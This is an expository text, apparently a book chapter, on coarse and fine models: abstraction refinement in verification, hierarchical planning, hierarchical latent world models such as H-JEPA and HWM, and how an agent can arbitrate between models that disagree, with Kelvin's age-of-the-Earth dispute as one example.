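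A counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, modulo 10, so 8 leads back to 0. The claim to check is that it never reaches 5. A coarse model groups the counter's values into the blocks 0–4, 5 and 6–9. Because 3 leads to 5, the coarse model has a path from the starting block, 0–4, to block 5, which breaks the claim. This counterexample is false, because replaying it in the fine model fails at the first step, where 0 leads to 2.

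This counterexample arises because 0, which the counter can reach, shares a block with 3, which leads to 5. Any split that separates 0 from 3 removes it. Splitting both large blocks by parity puts 0, 2 and 4 in one block and 6 and 8 in another, with the odd numbers elsewhere. The two even blocks lead only to themselves and each other, which proves the claim.

Finding the parity split takes some insight beyond what can be learned from the replay. Clarke and colleagues' program uses a simpler rule that separates the states the replay reached from the others in the block. On the counter, this rule first splits off 0. The next false counterexample runs from 0 through the block 1–4 to 5, and the rule splits off 2. The proof succeeds only after the rule has also split off 4, 6 and 8, which leaves eight blocks for ten states. Although each split was as small as possible, together they removed most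 of the benefit of having a coarse model.

In larger systems, even choosing one split is hard. Each state combines the values of many variables, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement that separates the two kinds of state is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from states of neither kind, which the program can put on either side. Clarke and colleagues' rule puts them all on the same side, which is quick but may create more blocks than necessary.

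The procedure always finishes if the fine model is finite, because every round splits a block and in the worst case the rounds continue until each fine state has its own block. With infinitely many states, it may run forever. Suppose the counter can go up or down by 2, never below 0 but with no upper limit, and the two starting blocks are 5 and everything else. The simple rule splits off 0, then 2, then 4, and continues through the even numbers forever. The parity split would still prove the claim at once.

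Clarke and colleagues tried the procedure on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which allows more than 10¹⁵⁰ states if each register holds one bit. Two other programs failed to verify the design, but theirs found a previously unknown bug after simplifying 144 variables and refining the coarse model three times. However, Fujitsu's engineers had first cut the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, and the program didn't check those cuts. A proof about the shorter version covers the whole chip only if the cuts were sound. On five public designs the procedure saved less time, from about a seventh in one case to three-quarters in the largest.

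### Neural networks

Interval analysis and splitting also work on neural networks. Suppose a tiny network sets the robot's speed from the clear distance ahead, *x*, which is between 0 and 2 metres. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad \text{speed} = h_1 - h_2.$$

The speed rises with the distance until it levels off at 1 metre per second. With intervals, *h*₁ lies in [0, 2] and *h*₂ in [0, 1], so the calculated speed lies in [−1, 2] and appears able to exceed the inspector's limit of 1.5. This is the *x* − *x* problem again, because the calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent when they in fact rise together.

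We can split the range of distances and analyse each part separately. For distances up to 1 metre, the speed lies in [0, 1]. For distances between 1 and 2 metres, the interval is [0, 2], which is still too wide. If we halve that part, both halves give [0.5, 1.5]. Three parts are therefore enough to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5.

Splitting is much harder when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs already produces more than a million combinations, and a camera image supplies thousands of inputs. Verification programs for neural networks are therefore designed to split only where it helps, and many replace intervals with tighter descriptions that keep some of the relations between neurons.

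### Plans that have no fine version

If a claim about everything that could happen, such as "the counter never reaches 5", holds in a permissive coarse model, it also holds in the fine one. A permissive model can also prove that something must happen eventually, though the extra behaviour it allows may prevent the proof. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If we merge green and yellow into "go", the coarse light can stay on "go" forever, so we can't use it to prove that the original light always returns to red.

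Something that is possible in the coarse model may not be possible in the fine one, because the coarse model can allow paths that the fine model rules out. A plan depends on such a path existing, so a plan that works in the coarse model may fail in the fine one.

For example, suppose a fence divides the area that the robot's route map marks as junction 13. The road from junction 12 arrives on the north side, and the road to bay 9 leaves from the south side. The map allows a trip from 12 to 13 and another from 13 to bay 9. The robot could drive either one from the right starting position, but it can't drive one after the other, so the plan "12, 13, bay 9" has no fine version.

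A hierarchy of models has the downward refinement property if the planner can turn every coarse plan into a fine one without going back to change the coarse plan. This can greatly reduce the number of sequences the planner has to search. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps with four possible moves at each, which gives about 1.1 trillion sequences. If a coarse plan divides the trip into five stretches of four steps, each stretch has only 256 sequences, for a total of 1,280. That calculation assumes the planner can solve each stretch separately and never has to change the coarse plan.

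Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describe the downward refinement property as a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". They model how much a planner has to search without it, depending on the probability that a coarse plan can be refined. Suppose one coarse plan in ten can be refined, and the planner needs a minute to test each. It will take about ten minutes on average to find a plan that works. If the planner could have solved the whole problem in the fine model in five minutes, using the coarse model has doubled the time. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* names this kind of backtracking between levels as a typical reason why abstraction slows a search down.

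One way to guarantee the property is to make the coarse model strict instead of permissive. The map would then include a road between two junctions only if the robot can drive it from every position in the first junction. The robot could start each stretch wherever the last one ended, so every coarse plan would have a fine version. (The realizable abstractions described earlier are a related, probabilistic approach.) But the strict map leaves out the road from junction 13 to bay 9, because a robot on the north side can't use it, and so it misses good plans for a robot that enters the junction from the south. Splitting the junction along the fence avoids both these missed plans and the permissive map's false alarms.

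### Upper and lower bounds

When outcomes are uncertain, the claim to check is often a probability, such as the robot's chance of reaching bay 9 on time. In a coarse version of a Markov decision process, the robot chooses an action, and a second kind of choice determines which fine state in the block the robot is really in.

*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) separates these choices by treating the coarse model as a game. One player, whom we call the detail player, picks a fine state from the current block. The action player then picks an action available in that state, and chance determines the next block.

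Suppose the robot finds an aisle blocked by a pallet or a forklift. If it waits, its probability of being on time is 0.2 for a pallet and 0.6 for a forklift. If it takes a detour, the probability is 0.5 either way. The best choice gives 0.5 for a pallet and 0.6 for a forklift, so the best achievable probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst choice gives 0.2 for a pallet and 0.5 for a forklift, so the worst is between 0.2 and 0.5. A model that did not separate the robot's choice from the type of obstacle would show only that both lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

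In general, let σ₁ be the detail player's strategy, σ₂ the action player's, and *p* the probability of reaching the target. The highest probability that any policy achieves in the fine model satisfies

$$\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} \;\le\; p^{\max} \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}.$$

The detail player works against the action player for the lower bound and with it for the upper bound. Similar bounds hold for the lowest probability and for expected rewards.

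These bounds apply to an agent that can see the fine state when it acts. Suppose one of two doors is locked, and the coarse model doesn't record which. An agent that sees which door is locked always gets through, so both bounds on its best result are 1. An agent that sees only the coarse state has to guess. If each door is equally likely to be locked, its first attempt succeeds half the time.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device choose its own network address. The device picks an address at random and sends four messages to ask whether another device is using it. Their largest model had eight existing devices, 64 addresses and 838,905 states. They grouped the free addresses together and the used addresses together, and simplified the messages in transit in a similar way, which left 881 states. In the slowest case, the expected time to finish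 was 8.23 seconds in the fine model, and the coarse model bounded it between 8.12 and 8.30 seconds.

The gap between the bounds also shows where to add detail. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that compares the detail player's choices for the two bounds. In the blocked aisle, the lower bound on the best result comes from the pallet and the upper bound from the forklift, so the program would put the two in separate blocks. It can stop once the gap is small enough for the purpose. If the robot needs only a 40 per cent chance of being on time, the bounds already show that some choice is good enough, and there is no need to split the block.

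Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that splitting blocks never loosens the bounds, and that in a finite model the gap between them eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. They started each test with only three blocks: the initial states, the target and everything else. For a Zeroconf model with 2,092,513 states, 128 refinements took 55 minutes and produced 855 blocks, with a relative gap below 0.0001. Other systems had less to merge. A FireWire protocol model shrank only from 4,093 states to 910, and a model of a randomised agreement protocol took more than nine hours.

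Their prototype built the complete fine model before simplifying it, so these tests show how small a good coarse model can be, but not how to avoid building the fine one. The framework also works with methods that derive a coarse model directly from a program. PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, uses the refinement method of Kattenbelt and colleagues to verify systems that combine probability with real-time clocks.

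### When the fine model is wrong

Like the robot's tests of its route map against its simulator, these guarantees only connect one model to another. A proof about a neural network, for example, may assume exact arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds every result. (Hardware faults, which can also void a proof, come up in the section on how an agent should model the computer it runs on.)

The inspector can reduce the risk by making the fine model more permissive too. If the proof covers every degree of slipperiness from a dry floor to a wet one, it no longer depends on one uncertain measurement. The wider range makes the proof harder and false alarms more likely, and the proof still doesn't cover oil on the floor or a wheel that comes loose.

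An error in the fine model can also hide a real danger that appears in the coarse model. The refinement procedure rejects a counterexample as false when the fine model can't reproduce it. Suppose the coarse model contains a path in which the rack tips on the ramp, and the simulator can't reproduce it because it has no variable for a worn tyre. The procedure will then refine the coarse model until that path disappears, even if the robot's tyres are worn.

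## Can a machine learn models at several levels from experience?

So far, somebody has had to supply the robot's levels: the junctions on the route map, the variables in the simulator, and the coarse-graining map between them. In 2026 several research groups trained systems that learn much of this from recordings of what a robot saw and did.

### Encoder, predictor and planner

These systems are latent world models, which have three parts. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and calculates the next latent state. A planner searches for actions that, according to the predictor, lead to the goal.

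The user sets the goal with a picture, for example of the robot standing in bay 9. Let *z*₁ and *z*_g be the latent states of the current picture and the goal picture, and let *F* give the state that the predictor expects after *h* actions. The planner looks for

$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \big\| F(z_1, a_{1:h}) - z_g \big\|.$$

One way to search is to try a few hundred random sequences of actions, keep those that end closest to the goal, and try variations on them. The robot then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

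The predictor trains without the rewards that bisimulation and value equivalence require. It learns by comparing its forecasts with what happened next in the recordings, so one model can be used for any goal that a picture can show.

Long plans are difficult for such a model because each forecast starts from the previous one, so errors build up. The search also grows with the length of the plan. In a simulated maze described below, a four-legged robot needs about 82 steps to reach its goal, and each step sets eight joint torques, so a full plan has about 650 numbers.

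A shorter plan can fail too, if the robot has to move away from the goal first. To move a cup, a robot arm must first reach down to it, which may make the scene look less like the goal picture. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a one-level planner never succeeded at this on a real arm. When the researchers also gave the planner a picture of the arm grasping the object, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials. The model could therefore predict what was needed, but the planner couldn't find the intermediate step.

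### Two predictors in one latent space

Hierarchies of this kind build on several earlier designs. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latent states instead of pixels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, one of its co-authors, for this approach. According to *Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026), Director, also from 2022, has a high-level planner that picks subgoals in latent space for a low-level policy to carry out. THICK, from 2024, separates the fast and slow parts of its latent state and uses changes in the slow part to mark out longer time steps. Director and THICK both learn from rewards, which ties them to particular tasks.

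*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) describes HWM, a system that needs no rewards. HWM has one encoder and two predictors. The fine predictor predicts the result of one action at a time. The coarse predictor looks further ahead and takes as input a macro-action, a short code that stands for a sequence of actions. Another network learns to turn action sequences into these codes, which have four numbers each on the robot arm.

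The coarse planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first state on its predicted path becomes a subgoal, and the fine planner searches for ordinary actions that reach it.

In a test on recordings of robot arms, the coarse predictor could forecast two seconds ahead in one step, while the fine one needed up to 16. The fine predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse one beyond a second and a half.

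On the real arm, HWM succeeded in moving a cup in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent, given only a picture of the final goal. Push-T is a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the start and goal were 75 time steps apart, adding a second level raised the success rate from 17 to 61 per cent. Making a one-level model larger did not have the same effect. At a distance of 50 steps, a one-level model with 98 million parameters succeeded 35 per cent of the time, while a two-level model with 94 million succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

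### A latent space for each level

When all levels share one latent space, it can be hard to judge how close a robot is to a distant goal. Suppose the goal picture shows the warehouse robot in bay 9 with its wheels turned slightly left. A detailed latent state records the wheels as well as the bay, so a robot in the wrong bay with its wheels turned left may seem closer to the goal than it is. H-JEPA, which appeared in October 2026, gives each level its own latent space.

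Level 1 encodes one image for every five time steps of the simulation. Level 2 encodes every second level-1 state again, and each further level does the same with the states of the level below it. One prediction therefore covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 time steps, depending on the level. Each level above the first also combines two actions from the level below into one macro-action.

The training loss for level ℓ is

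$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{t=1}^{c}\big\|F^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell)}_{\le t}, a^{(\ell)}_{\le t}) - z^{(\ell)}_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)}),$$

where *c* is the number of predictions in a training sample and *Z* is a batch of latent states. The first term is the prediction error. An encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same latent state, which would be perfectly predictable and useless. The second term prevents this by penalising batches whose states are not spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The levels train together, and prediction errors at an upper level also adjust the encoders below it.

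Planning starts at the top, where the planner looks for macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal. The first state on that path, *ẑ*\*, is the subgoal for the level below. Because the two levels have different latent spaces, the lower planner encodes its own prediction upwards before comparing them:

$$\min_{a}\; \big\|E^{(\ell+1)}\big(\hat z^{(\ell)}(a)\big) - \hat z^{*(\ell+1)}\big\|^2.$$

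The encoder *E* is a learned coarse-graining map. The upper level doesn't have to specify where each leg should be, because any fine state that *E* maps to the subgoal will do. This avoids the warehouse robot's difficulty of turning "junction 12" into one exact position. Each level sets a subgoal for the one below until level 1 produces ordinary actions. In the simulated tests, the system carried out ten time steps before planning again.

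### What the extra levels achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on four simulated tasks. These include FourRoom, where a dot finds its way between rooms while a second dot wanders and sometimes jumps at random; Visual AntMaze, the maze with the four-legged robot; and Cube, where an arm picks up a cube. The table gives the percentage of 50 tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

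| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 41 | 81 | 96 | 80 |
| Visual AntMaze | 18 | 39 | 73 | 63 |
| Cube | 32 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 40 | 45 | 17 | 1 |

The three-level planner also used less computation than the one-level planner on AntMaze. Cube's tasks are so short that the planner skipped the third and fourth levels, so the improvement from two levels to three must have come from something other than planning at the third level, perhaps that level's effect on training.

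To test whether separate latent spaces matter, Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with a version of HWM they built with the same code and data, in which all levels share one latent space. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version on AntMaze. It had a smaller advantage on Cube and little or none on FourRoom and Push-T.

They also planned with level 1 alone, but measured the distance to the goal in an upper level's latent space. With the two-level model, this succeeded on 31 per cent of AntMaze tasks, compared with 39 per cent for the full planner. With the three-level model, it succeeded on at most 22 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the full planner. A better distance measure can therefore explain much of the gain from a second level, but the large gain from a third level also depends on planning with subgoals.

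The failure on Push-T probably comes from a lack of data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Each training clip has to fit within one recorded episode, and Push-T episodes last only 125 time steps on average. The three-level model needs clips of at least 61 steps and the four-level model needs 121, so they have only 58 and 14 per cent as many clips as the one-level model. The four-level model's performance is consistent with this explanation, since its bottom level succeeded on only 1 per cent of tasks even when it planned alone. But a lack of data doesn't fully explain the three-level result, because that model's bottom level succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks alone and adding the upper levels reduced this to 17 per cent.

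The kind of data each level is trained on also matters. In a separate test on AntMaze, the researchers trained level 1 on random wandering and level 2 on purposeful trips through the maze, and the two-level planner succeeded 67 per cent of the time. When they swapped the two sets of recordings, the success rate fell to 2 per cent.

### Which details disappear

No one specifies what H-JEPA's upper levels should leave out. To find out what they keep, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts about the scene from the latent states. On AntMaze, the robot's position was easy to recover at every level, but its posture became harder to recover higher up. In FourRoom, the upper levels lost the position of the wandering dot. This fits their training, because an encoder can lower its level's prediction error by discarding whatever is unpredictable over a long jump.

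Level 2 dropped much less detail in some datasets than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each scene change. In three datasets, the fastest part changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest, and level 2 dropped fast detail. In the other three, including Push-T and Cube, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 dropped very little. Six datasets can show only a correlation, and a fast motion that repeats regularly may still be predictable. Still, the result matches the theory of closure, in which a coarse model can most easily omit variables that change much faster than the ones it keeps.

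The most predictable information may also be the wrong information to keep. DROID contains recordings of real robots, with the room, lighting and objects changing from one episode to the next. Within an episode, the background is easy to predict but the arm is not. Trained as above, the model encoded the background and lost the arm, and its plans were useless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss term that requires the model to infer the action between two successive latent states, so the encoder has to keep whatever the robot's actions change. With this term, a second level improved plans on DROID, but they only compared the plans with recorded movements and did not run them on a robot.

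### When a second level makes planning worse

H-JEPA extends a one-level system called LeWorldModel. In July 2026, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues tried a simpler extension in *Mind the Gap*. They left a trained LeWorldModel unchanged and added a second predictor with macro-actions, much as in HWM. The extra level made planning worse on Push-T.

| Planner | Start and goal 50 steps apart | 75 steps apart |
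|---|---|---|
| One level | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, restricted search | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Two levels, restricted search, fixed subgoals | 64.0% | 22.0% |

When the researchers replaced the planner's subgoals with real later states from a recording, the lower level succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time at a distance of 50 steps, so it was not the main problem.

The problem was in the search for macro-actions. The upper predictor had learned only from codes for real action sequences, but the planner could try any 32 numbers, including codes that no action sequence would produce. The predictor is unreliable for such codes, and a search for the best predicted result tends to choose codes for which it wrongly predicts success. In a two-jump test with macro-actions from the recordings, the error was 0.081 after the first jump and 0.216 after the second. With macro-actions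 chosen by the planner, it was 0.347 after the first and 0.011 after the second. The plans appeared to end almost exactly at the goal, but they passed through an intermediate state that made a poor subgoal.

Caselli and colleagues therefore restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data, which helped at both distances. At 50 steps, the robot did better still when it made one coarse plan at the start and followed its subgoals without revision, but at 75 steps it did better when it kept revising the plan. Some of the restricted planner's advantage over the one-level planner may be luck, since the researchers reported the best of eight settings for the former and the best of three for the latter. H-JEPA's figures are more reliable in this respect, because Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on one set of tasks and tested them on another.

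HWM and H-JEPA also keep each number in a macro-action within the range seen in training. The result for LeWorldModel suggests that such limits are essential to the method, though they still allow some unfamiliar combinations of numbers.

### Coarse and fine predictions of traffic

*Orbis 2* uses two levels to generate video of what a driver might see next. Its upper predictor forecasts the general structure of the scene twice a second. The lower predictor uses that forecast to generate ten detailed frames a second. The system follows steering commands but does not plan a route.

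Mittal and colleagues compared smaller versions by measuring how much the generated videos differed statistically from real ones. Over 16 seconds, a single detailed predictor scored better overall than the two-level model (170 against 209, where lower is better), but its videos deteriorated about twice as fast. Much of the two-level model's stability came from a training stage in which the upper predictor had to remove random noise from whole sequences. Without that stage, the two-level model's videos deteriorated about as fast as the single predictor's.

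The upper level's time step also had to suit how coarsely it described the scene. When it made forecasts ten times a second instead of twice, the traffic in the videos gradually came to a stop. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to a latent state too coarse to capture the small movements within a tenth of a second.

### Agreement between the levels

These experiments are good evidence that a machine can learn useful coarse models from recordings, and that such models make long plans easier. They don't show that a machine can discover how many levels a task needs, because designers still choose the number of levels and the lengths of the jumps. A badly chosen extra level can do harm. Apart from HWM's trials on a robot arm, the evidence comes from simulations and recordings.

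In H-JEPA, all levels learn from the same recordings, and each upper level encodes the states below it. This encourages the levels to agree, but no term in the training loss compares their forecasts. One could compare them directly with a test like the two-route test for causal models. The first route runs level 1 for two steps and encodes the result, and the second encodes the starting state and runs level 2 for one step. If both levels forecast the recorded future well, the two routes should give similar answers in familiar situations, but they may disagree in unfamiliar ones. LeWorldModel's macro-actions show that a planner's search can lead to such unfamiliar situations.

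The lower planner measures this kind of disagreement when it compares its own forecast with a subgoal, but it changes only its actions and leaves the subgoal and both models as they are. On Push-T and Cube, H-JEPA also applies a small penalty when the lower level's actions differ from the upper level's macro-action, which again adjusts only the plan. In Orbis 2, the lower predictor is trained with the true coarse future but then has to use a forecast, so its training doesn't prepare it for the upper level's mistakes. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that training the two latent spaces separately limits how the levels interact.

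If H-JEPA's lower planner can't reach a subgoal, it returns the actions that come closest. The robot carries out the first of them, and all the levels plan again from a new image. This may be enough, but the upper planner receives no report that the subgoal was unreachable, so it could choose the same one again. HWM has a similar weakness. In tests with the robot arm, its coarse plans were often sensible as a whole but included subgoals that the lower planner couldn't reach. This happened more often with longer macro-action codes, but with very short ones the coarse plans didn't work at all. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* leaves adding feedback from the lower planner to the upper one to future work.

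None of the four systems has a self-model like the warehouse robot's description of its own program. H-JEPA comes closest on AntMaze, where level 1 receives 27 measurements of the robot's joints and body and predicts how they will change. But H-JEPA has no model of its planner, so it can't predict how long a search will take or what it will decide after the next image. Its designers set the limits on each search and a timetable for how far ahead each level looks. The system therefore can't judge whether a closer look at the next corner is worth the time.

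## Which model should an agent trust when two levels disagree?

Suppose the warehouse robot has to take a heavy rack to an annex. The route map gives 10 minutes for the trip, and the simulator gives 14. If the annex is open for another 30 minutes, the robot can set off, because both figures lead to the same choice. If the annex closes in 12 minutes, the robot has to decide how far to trust each model, which is the task of arbitration.

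As earlier sections showed, the finer model may be the wrong one, so an agent can't rely on a fixed rule such as "trust the finer model."

### Finding the cause

A gap of 4 minutes could have several causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The coarse model is outside its range | The map's times come from trips with light loads | Simulate a light load and see whether the gap closes |
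| The fine model leaves something out | The simulated robot waits for a door that staff now leave open | Drive part of the route and compare real times with simulated ones |
| The fine model starts from poor data | The figure for slipperiness dates from a wet morning | Measure again, or rerun with every value the sensors allow |
| The calculation is faulty | The time step is too long, which makes the simulated load sway | Halve the time step, and run a case with a known answer |
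| The map between levels is wrong | The route map times the trip to the annex door, the simulator to a shelf inside | Convert the simulated trip into junctions and compare the times stage by stage |

It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because comparing the two end points takes almost no time, while driving part of the route may take minutes. But only the drive compares the whole simulator with the real building. For example, if the gap closes when the robot simulates a light load, that shows only that the simulated weight causes the gap. A simulator that exaggerates the effect of weight would give the same result, and only real trips with heavy loads could reveal the mistake.

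### Weighting two estimates

The gap may also be ordinary error. Suppose the robot's records show that neither model is too high or too low on average, and that the standard error, the typical size of a model's mistakes, is 2 minutes for the map and 1 minute for the simulator. The robot can then combine the two estimates. The weight on the map that gives the smallest expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_s^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_s}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_s},$$

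where σₘ and σₛ are the standard errors of the map and the simulator, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The simulator gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*.

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the map's weight is 1/5. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2 minutes, with a standard error of 0.9.

But models of the same building often share errors because people fit them to the same records. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the map is zero, because the map's error behaves like the simulator's error with unrelated noise added. With a correlation of 0.8, the weight is −1/3 and the estimate is 15.3 minutes, which is higher than either model's. The map then tends to err in the same direction as the simulator but by more, so its low figure suggests that the simulator's is too low as well. A robot would need a long record of trips before it could rely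 on such a correction.

Before averaging, the robot should check whether a gap this big is plausible. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the models will differ by 4 minutes or more on about 7 per cent of trips. With a correlation of 0.5 this falls to 2 per cent, and with 0.8 to 0.3 per cent. When the errors are usually correlated, a wide gap suggests that something in the table above has gone wrong, and averaging would hide it.

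Bayesian model averaging treats the models as competing alternatives and, as the first section explained, eventually puts all its weight on one. It is also misleading before then. With equal weights, it predicts that the trip will take either about 10 minutes or about 14, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes, which is larger than either model's own error. That prediction would be reasonable if the robot knew that one model had failed but not which. But if both models approximate the same trip, each estimate is evidence about the true time, and combining them should give a more precise estimate than either alone.

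Stacking, the alternative that Yao and colleagues developed, chooses weights by how well the combined forecast would have predicted cases left out of the fitting. It doesn't require any model to be true. But in its basic form, it uses the same weights for a box of gloves as for a rack of paint, although the map is much more accurate for one than the other.

### When more detail predicts worse

A fine-grained model can lose accuracy over time even if its laws are perfect. For example, suppose the law repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Each step doubles a small starting error. An error of 10⁻⁶ grows to 10⁻⁶ × 2¹⁷, or about 0.13, after 17 steps, and the forecast soon becomes useless. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps.

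A much coarser model does better from then on. For nearly every starting number, the sequence spreads evenly over the range, so the coarse model can always predict 0.5 and be off by 0.25 on average. A detailed forecast that has lost all connection with the true sequence is off by 0.33 on average. Similarly, a detailed weather forecast for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead is hardly better than the seasonal average.

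The robot can estimate this horizon by running the simulator twice, from starting values that differ by about the error of its sensors. Once the runs diverge, neither reliably forecasts details. The robot can still average many such runs, and the average will move towards the coarse prediction as the details become unpredictable.

A more detailed model also predicts less accurately when there is too little data to support the detail. Suppose the robot carries 20 types of load, has timed two trips with each, and must predict the mean time for each type. Individual trips vary with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, while the true means for the types vary with a standard deviation of only 2 seconds. The finer model, which uses a separate average for each type, has a typical error of 4.2 seconds because each average depends on two noisy trips. A single average for all loads has a typical error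 of 2.2 seconds. The finer model is more accurate only when the robot has timed more than nine trips with each type.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Nineteenth-century scientists faced a conflict between levels when they tried to work out the age of the Earth. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter retell the dispute in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007).

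The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot solid ball and has been losing heat through its surface ever since. As the cool outer layer thickens, the temperature rises more gradually with depth. If *T*₀ is the initial temperature, *G* the rise in temperature per metre of depth near the surface, and κ a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock, the age is

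$$t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}.$$

Kelvin used an initial temperature of 3,900°C and a rise of about 36°C per kilometre of depth. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he put the Earth's age between 24 million and 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million.

Geologists had no comparable theory. They reasoned from rocks and landscapes, which seemed to need far more time to form. When Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted 10 billion years, Ramsay said yes and admitted that he couldn't follow the physicists' reasons for setting a limit.

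The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. England and colleagues find that Kelvin's calculation still gives an age between 24 million and 96 million years when it uses modern values for his inputs, so better data would not have corrected his error.

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, accepted the arithmetic and found the mistake in the assumptions. In 1895 he pointed out that heat might move much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. If a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a circulating fluid interior, the interior keeps supplying heat to the lid, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface can last for billions of years. Perry's model fitted the measurements for any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

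Kelvin's evidence against a fluid interior came from studies of tides in the solid Earth, which showed that the outer part of the planet, to a depth of at least 1,500 kilometres, was as rigid as steel. But tides take hours, and Perry replied that rock which is rigid over short periods could flow over millions of years. He mentioned cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used in demonstrations because it is brittle at first but flows over months. Kelvin had applied a result from one timescale to another where it didn't hold.

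England and colleagues show that including the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, although a popular version of the story blames his error on not knowing about it. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres, and the radioactive material there produces too little to matter.

Kelvin was also misled when his age for the Earth matched his separate calculation that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. The match made him more confident, but the solar calculation was also wrong, for the unrelated reason that nobody yet knew that nuclear fusion powers the Sun.

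The geologists were right that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low, but their own estimates were at least as inaccurate. Their evidence showed that something was wrong with the physics, but not what. Perry's successful alternative used the same kind of physics as Kelvin's, rather than a coarser model, and added a distinction Kelvin had left out, between a rigid lid and a moving interior.

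### When the finer model was right

Thermodynamics and the more detailed kinetic theory made conflicting predictions about Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water. Thermodynamics describes heat without reference to molecules. If its second law held exactly, a grain could not keep moving by drawing energy from water of uniform temperature. Kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, implied that the grain would never stop moving, because molecules strike it unevenly from all sides.

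In 1905 Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate how far the grain should travel. The typical distance grows with the square root of time. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across in water, he predicted a distance along one direction of about 6 thousandths of a millimetre in one minute, which implies about 12 thousandths in four minutes. From 1908 Jean Perrin published measurements that agreed with the theory and helped persuade Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading sceptic, that atoms exist.

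Here the coarse model was outside its range. For a body as heavy as a rack of paint, the effect is too small to notice, and engineers still use the second law as if it were exact. Einstein's theory also made a specific prediction that thermodynamics didn't, so an experiment could show which was right. The fine model, which proved correct, described the statistics of molecular collisions without following individual molecules.

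### Learning how wrong a model is

An agent can also keep an imperfect model and learn its errors. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out a method for doing this when some of the model's settings are unknown. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the relation between a simulator and an observation as

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

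Here *zᵢ* is the observation, η is the simulator's output for conditions *xᵢ* and settings θ, and ε is measurement error. The added term δ, called the discrepancy, is the difference between reality and the simulator's output even with the best settings. Its form is unknown, so the method starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and updates it as data arrive.

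In O'Hagan's example, a machine without friction would produce 0.65 times the effort put in. Friction lowers the real output, and the shortfall grows as effort increases. If we ignore this discrepancy and fit a straight line to 11 observations, for efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimated slope is 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 observations, the slope is 0.571 and the standard error falls to 0.012, so the extra data make us more confident in a wrong value.

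The warehouse robot could make this mistake with slipperiness. If hot motors slow it down and the simulator has no variable for temperature, the robot may raise its slipperiness estimate until the simulated travel times match the real ones. The simulator would then give accurate travel times on hot days but poor predictions of whether a rack will slide.

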